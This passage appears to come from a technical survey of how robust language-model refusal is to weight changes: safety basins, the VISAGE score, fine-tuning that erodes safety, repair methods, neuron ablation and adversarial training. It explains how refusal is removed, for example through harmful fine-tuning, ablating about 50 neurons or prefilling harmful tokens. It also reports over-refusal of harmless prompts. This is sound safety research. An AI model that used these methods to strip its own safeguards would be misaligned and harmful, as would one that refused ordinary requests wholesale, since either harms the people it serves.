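No published study appears to have varied wording and response position together. An experiment could take 100 harmful requests in five wordings each, begin the responses with 0, 5, 50 or 500 tokens of harmful text, and sample 20 continuations for each combination, for a total of 40,000. Every wording of a request should be followed by the same harmful text, so that only the prompt differs. Harmless requests with harmless starts would show whether the model also stops when it has no reason to. If the model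 recovers equally often for all wordings, the two kinds of depth are largely separate. If it recovers least often for the wordings it failed to refuse at the start, it probably doesn't recognise the harm in those wordings at either stage.

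## How stable refusal is when the weights change

Safety training adjusts a model's weights, so later changes to the weights can undo it. This matters most for open models, which anyone can train further, but companies also adapt their own models to new tasks after safety training. Weight depth is the amount of change to the weights that refusal survives, and it depends heavily on the direction of the change.

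### A basin in weight space

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured weight depth by adding random noise to four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They drew a random direction $\hat d$ and scaled it so that, in each layer, it was as long as the layer's own weights. They then calculated

$$f(\alpha)=S(\theta+\alpha\hat d),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $S$ is the ASR on 80 AdvBench requests. At $\alpha=0.1$, the change to each layer is a tenth as long as the layer's weights.

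In all four models, the ASR stayed low for small values of $\alpha$ and then rose abruptly. Peng and colleagues named the flat region the safety basin. It was wider in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 than in the 7-billion-weight version. Llama 2's scores on three general-knowledge subjects changed more gradually, and small random changes to the weights sometimes improved them.

Part of the step comes from counting refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases. A model that wrote nonsense counted as fully unsafe, and Llama 2 did write nonsense at $\alpha=\pm0.5$. But refusal can also disappear while the model still works. At $\alpha=-0.25$, Llama 2 solved a simple arithmetic problem and began to answer a harmful request. At $\alpha=0.25$, it refused the request but failed to solve the problem. A basin also appeared when a safety classifier evaluated the responses.

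### Averaging over the basin

To compare models, Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE, the average safety margin over the random changes:

$$\text{VISAGE}=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\left[100-S(\alpha)\right],\qquad S(\alpha)<100.$$

Suppose that 11 evenly spaced measurements give these results:

| $\alpha$ | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
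|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 100 | 100 |

The safety margins add up to 500. The condition $S(\alpha)<100$ leaves out the five points where the model always fails, so VISAGE is $500/6\approx83$. Without the condition, it would be $500/11\approx45$. Taken literally, the score measures a basin's depth more than its width, because a basin with a flat bottom and vertical walls scores 100 however narrow it is.

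Peng and colleagues proposed the VISAGE score to predict how much refusal a model will lose in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Llama 2 7B scored 85.3 and Vicuna 7B, another chat model, scored 73.3. After fine-tuning on small sets of harmful examples, the attack success rate was 85% to 95% for Llama 2 and 89% to 97% for Vicuna. The model with the higher score had the lower range, as predicted, but the test covers only two models, and both lost nearly all their refusals. Peng and colleagues also report Vicuna's score as 77.4 elsewhere, so the score seems uncertain by a few points.

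The choice of examples had a much larger effect. Mixing the largest harmful set with an equal number of safe examples kept the attack success rate after fine-tuning to 0.2% for Llama 2 and 1.3% for Vicuna.

### Random and chosen directions

Random noise is a mild test because in a space with billions of dimensions, a random step hardly moves towards any particular boundary. In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared random directions with the most damaging direction they could find by optimisation in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model. They found basins along the random directions, but along the optimised direction the models lost safety, maths, coding and basic language ability at the smallest step plotted. Because all of these failed together, the result is evidence of how easily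 a model breaks, but it doesn't show how easily a working model starts to comply.

Directions produced by fine-tuning fell in between. Chen and colleagues scaled each one to the same length as the random directions. The direction from Qwen to its developer's later version gave a basin much like those of the random directions. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions gave a narrower basin, and all abilities quickly disappeared along the direction produced by fine-tuning on harmful examples.

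Their results also suggest that safety is not the only ability with a basin. As random noise was added to the weights, performance on maths, coding and general knowledge also stayed almost constant and then collapsed. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was about as wide as the basin for basic language ability, so the models kept refusing until roughly the point where they lost basic language ability.

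A basin for random noise does give some guarantee against chosen changes, but a very small one. The argument is the one behind randomised smoothing of text, applied to weights. Suppose we add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight, and the average safety score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is $p$. If someone then moves the weights by a distance $D$ in any direction, the average score of the noisy model is still at least

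$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{D}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For Qwen 2.5 7B, Chen and colleagues report $\sigma=0.003$ and $p\ge0.9$. The bound stays above one half as long as $D$ is below $1.28\times0.003\approx0.0038$. The random noise itself, spread over about 7 billion weights, has a length of about $0.003\times\sqrt{7\times10^9}\approx250$. The model therefore tolerates random changes about 65,000 times as long as the chosen changes covered by the guarantee.

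### Keeping fine-tuning inside the basin

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, looked for directions in which fine-tuning can change a model's weights safely. They subtracted the weights of a base model from those of its safety-trained version and called the difference the alignment direction. Moving Llama 2 7B's weights along this direction preserved safety over a wide range, while moving them in the direction of harmful fine-tuning quickly destroyed it. They call this pattern a narrow safety basin.

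They conclude that changes at right angles to the alignment direction are dangerous. This is too broad. Almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the alignment direction, and Peng and colleagues found that moderate random changes are usually safe, so the dangerous directions must be a small subset of those at right angles.

Their method adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

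$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\lVert\Delta W_\perp\rVert^2,$$

where $\Delta W_\perp$ is the part of the weight change at right angles to the alignment direction and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 1,000 examples, of which between 0% and 20% were harmful. On average, the penalty reduced unsafe responses from 21.5% to 4.1%, and accuracy on the task stayed at about 83%. The penalty also discourages harmless changes, so it may work partly by keeping the model close to its original weights. Comparing it with a penalty on the whole weight change would show how much the direction matters.

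Another approach repairs the model afterwards. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned three models on 15,000 harmless examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the share of harmful responses from 1.4% to 25.5%. Their repair changes the weights by approximately

$$\Delta\theta=H^{-1}g,$$

where $g$ is the direction that most quickly makes harmful text less likely, and $H$ is the curvature of the task loss, meaning how sharply that loss bends as the weights change. Suppose $g$ is 1 for each of two weights, and the curvatures are 10 and 0.1. The repair then changes the first weight by 0.1 and the second by 10, so most of the change goes where the task is least sensitive.

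The repair reduced harmful responses to 3.0% in Llama and from 24.7% to 1.5% in Qwen 2.5 7B. It also raised Qwen's VISAGE score to 56.1, compared with 21.1 after ordinary fine-tuning and 28.8 and 32.1 with two rival methods. Response depth improved much less. When the researchers began Llama's response with four tokens that weren't a refusal, the repaired model gave harmful answers 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% without the repair and 47.4% before any fine-tuning.

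Bach and colleagues argue that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weights without erasing it. Their main evidence is that a model's losses on harmful examples before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of at least 0.77, while the correlations on other data were much lower. But a uniform shift in the losses doesn't affect the correlation. If fine-tuning lowered the loss on every harmful example by the same amount, making them all easier for the model to produce, the correlation would be 1, and the model could still have stopped refusing.

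### Which harmless examples do the damage

In a later paper, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked why harmless data weakens refusal. They ranked harmless training examples by gradient size, which is roughly how much each example would change the weights. They then fine-tuned models on 3,000 examples chosen in different ways.

| Examples used | Qwen 2.5 7B: VISAGE | Qwen 2.5 7B: ASR | Llama 3.1 8B: VISAGE | Llama 3.1 8B: ASR |
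|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |
| Random | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Medium gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |

The examples with the largest gradients often required very short answers, unlike the model's usual style. In a separate test, training on the examples with the smallest gradients preserved refusal even better, but it lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

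VISAGE and the ASR change together in the table, partly because VISAGE includes the ASR at and near the unperturbed weights. The starting scores are a better test of whether VISAGE predicts the ASR after fine-tuning, but Qwen began with the higher VISAGE score and still had the higher ASR after all three kinds of fine-tuning. However, the researchers adjusted the range of $\alpha$ for each model, so the two starting scores may not be comparable.

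The order reversed when the models were fine-tuned on four tasks in sequence. With standard fine-tuning, the attack success rate averaged over the stages was 36.7% for Qwen and 44.2% for Llama. Choosing medium-gradient examples reduced it to 10.2% and 18.3%.

### Fifty neurons and what they control

If refusal depends on only a few parts of the model, a small targeted change could remove it even from a wide basin. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for individual neurons that control refusal. They measured the refusal gap, which is the average score a model gives to first words such as "Sorry" minus the average for words such as "Sure". They then altered the harm-related words in a prompt and ranked each neuron $n$ by the size of

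$$I_n=c_n\,\Delta a_n.$$

$\Delta a_n$ is the change in the neuron's activation, and $c_n$ is how strongly the neuron pushes the model towards refusal words. So a neuron ranks highly only if it both reacts to the altered words and influences the opening.

Chosen changes again affected refusal far more than random ones. In Qwen3 4B, switching off the top 50 of 350,208 neurons reduced the refusal gap by 57% on 200 new harmful prompts, while switching off 50 random neurons changed it by 0.2%.

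However, the 50 neurons mostly control how the model refuses. Switching them off changed the type of response to 80% of 520 harmful requests, usually from a standard refusal to a warning about illegality. Only three responses gave harmful content, all with disclaimers. In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues report that 12 of 14 refused prompts "flipped" to compliance. That test capped responses at 60 tokens and may have counted warnings as compliance. So switching off the neurons appears to remove either most refusals or almost none, depending on how the responses are labeled.

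They attribute the surviving warnings to pretraining. This explanation would have to be tested on the base model, because the base models Qi and colleagues tested usually gave harmful answers.

Across 13 models, the result depended on the architecture. Switching off the top neurons reduced the gap by 61% in Qwen3 4B, by 39% in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, and not at all in Gemma 2 9B. In the Llama model, switching off 1,000 neurons stopped all 12 refusals tested but degraded about half of the responses.

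A larger intervention removed more refusals. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) switched off 0.1% of these neuron activations in eight models. Refusal of 100 harmful requests fell from 90% to 34% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 86% to 18% in Llama 3.1 70B, and from 87% to 2% in Qwen 2.5 7B. But a score for how fully the models complied rose by an average of only 6% in the Llama models and 31% in the Qwen models. Many of the requests that the models stopped refusing, especially in Llama, therefore still didn't get useful harmful answers.

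### Three ways to train refusal

The number of components that carry refusal may also depend on how developers train a model to refuse. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* trained each of three base models in three ways: on ordinary example answers, on example answers that begin with reasoning about safety, and on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on 2,000 adversarial prompts, then the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

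| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| Ordinary examples | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| Examples with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| Preference pairs | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

Preference training gave the lowest ASR in every model, but it also used different data. Its 11,179 preference pairs came from a safety dataset, while the other two methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. This difference may explain some of the lower ASR and the frequent refusal of harmless requests.

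To locate refusal, the researchers copied activations between matched harmful and harmless prompts and measured the effect. In Llama, the component with the largest effect was a single attention head after training on ordinary examples, and a feed-forward block near the end of the network after training with reasoning. In Gemma, training on either ordinary examples or preference pairs spread the effect fairly evenly over the components tested.

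The researchers also tried to strengthen refusal by steering, which means adding a refusal direction to the activations. Strong steering reduced accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 35.5% to zero in the Llama model trained on ordinary examples, but accuracy hardly changed in Gemma. Steering a single attention head had little effect in the Gemma model trained on ordinary examples, probably because many other components also contributed.

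The paper describes a "trilemma" in which no method produced refusal that was at once spread over many components, separate from general ability, and easy to correct with small edits. The first and last of these goals are in some tension, since a small edit has less influence on a widely distributed mechanism. But results from nine trained models of similar size can't establish that the three goals are incompatible.

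### Refusal under repeated adversarial training

Developers can also train a model against adversarial prompts and keep updating those prompts as the model changes. If the attack success rate falls, the model may have learned a better boundary between harmful and harmless requests or may just refuse more of everything. The mechanism that produces refusal may also have moved within the model. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in Mistral 7B.

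| Training step | ASR, fixed prompts | ASR, prompts optimised for that step | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Harmless requests answered at least partly helpfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 63.3% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 86.7% |

The perfect result at step 50 came only from broader refusal, which had made the model useless. The model became vulnerable again as it regained its helpfulness. Prompts optimised against each version succeeded far more often than the fixed prompts, which had made the later versions look much safer than they were.

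The mechanism did move to an earlier layer. Lan and colleagues searched for the direction that best controlled refusal without much effect on harmless prompts. They found it in layer 23 or 24 up to step 100 and in the first layer at steps 250 and 500. But moving the mechanism doesn't make a model robust, because in a model with ordinary fine-tuning it had already moved to an early layer by step 50, when that model's attack success rate was 50.5%.

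At step 500, removing three directions from the first layer cut the attack success rate on the fixed prompts from 25% to zero and raised refusal of harmless XSTest prompts from 22.8% to 96.8%. Arditi and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing a refusal direction reduced refusal. A change in the first layer affects every later layer, so removing random directions from it would help to show whether these three control refusal or whether removing them disrupts the model more generally.

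### What a safety basin implies about prompts

A model can have a broad safety basin without having a broad refusal basin. Suppose two models refuse whenever an internal signal is above 5, and a small random change to the weights shifts the signal by up to 1. In model G, the signal is 10 if the request contains an alarming word and 0 otherwise. In model H, it is 5.2 for every wording of a harmful request. Model G still refuses requests containing the alarming word after the weight change, so it has a broad safety basin, but it complies if that word is replaced. Model H refuses every wording, but the same small weight change can end all of these refusals.

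Llama 2 7B Chat somewhat resembles model G. It has a VISAGE score of 85.3, measured on plainly worded requests, but it often answers harmful requests placed in a longer context or disguised as code.

Peng and colleagues varied both the prompts and the weights. An early version of Mistral 7B scored 74.1 with its default system prompt, 20.8 with no system prompt and 85.7 with Llama 2's. The model was the same each time, so a safety basin depends on the prompts as well as the weights.

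They also tested Llama 2 with six optimised prompts from a public collection, four of which worked. Some small random changes to the weights made the model refuse more of them. This fits the evidence that optimised prompts lie in narrow pockets, although four prompts is a very small sample. A random weight change can therefore make a model safer against one set of prompts, but we can't tell from this how the model would respond to others.

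Chen and colleagues show mathematically that replacing a token in the prompt has the same effect on the model's input as changing the weights that store that token's embedding. The guarantee for weight changes therefore also covers replacing a token with another whose embedding is close enough. For Qwen 2.5 7B, this includes some pairs, such as the same word with and without a leading space, but very few replacements of one ordinary word by another.
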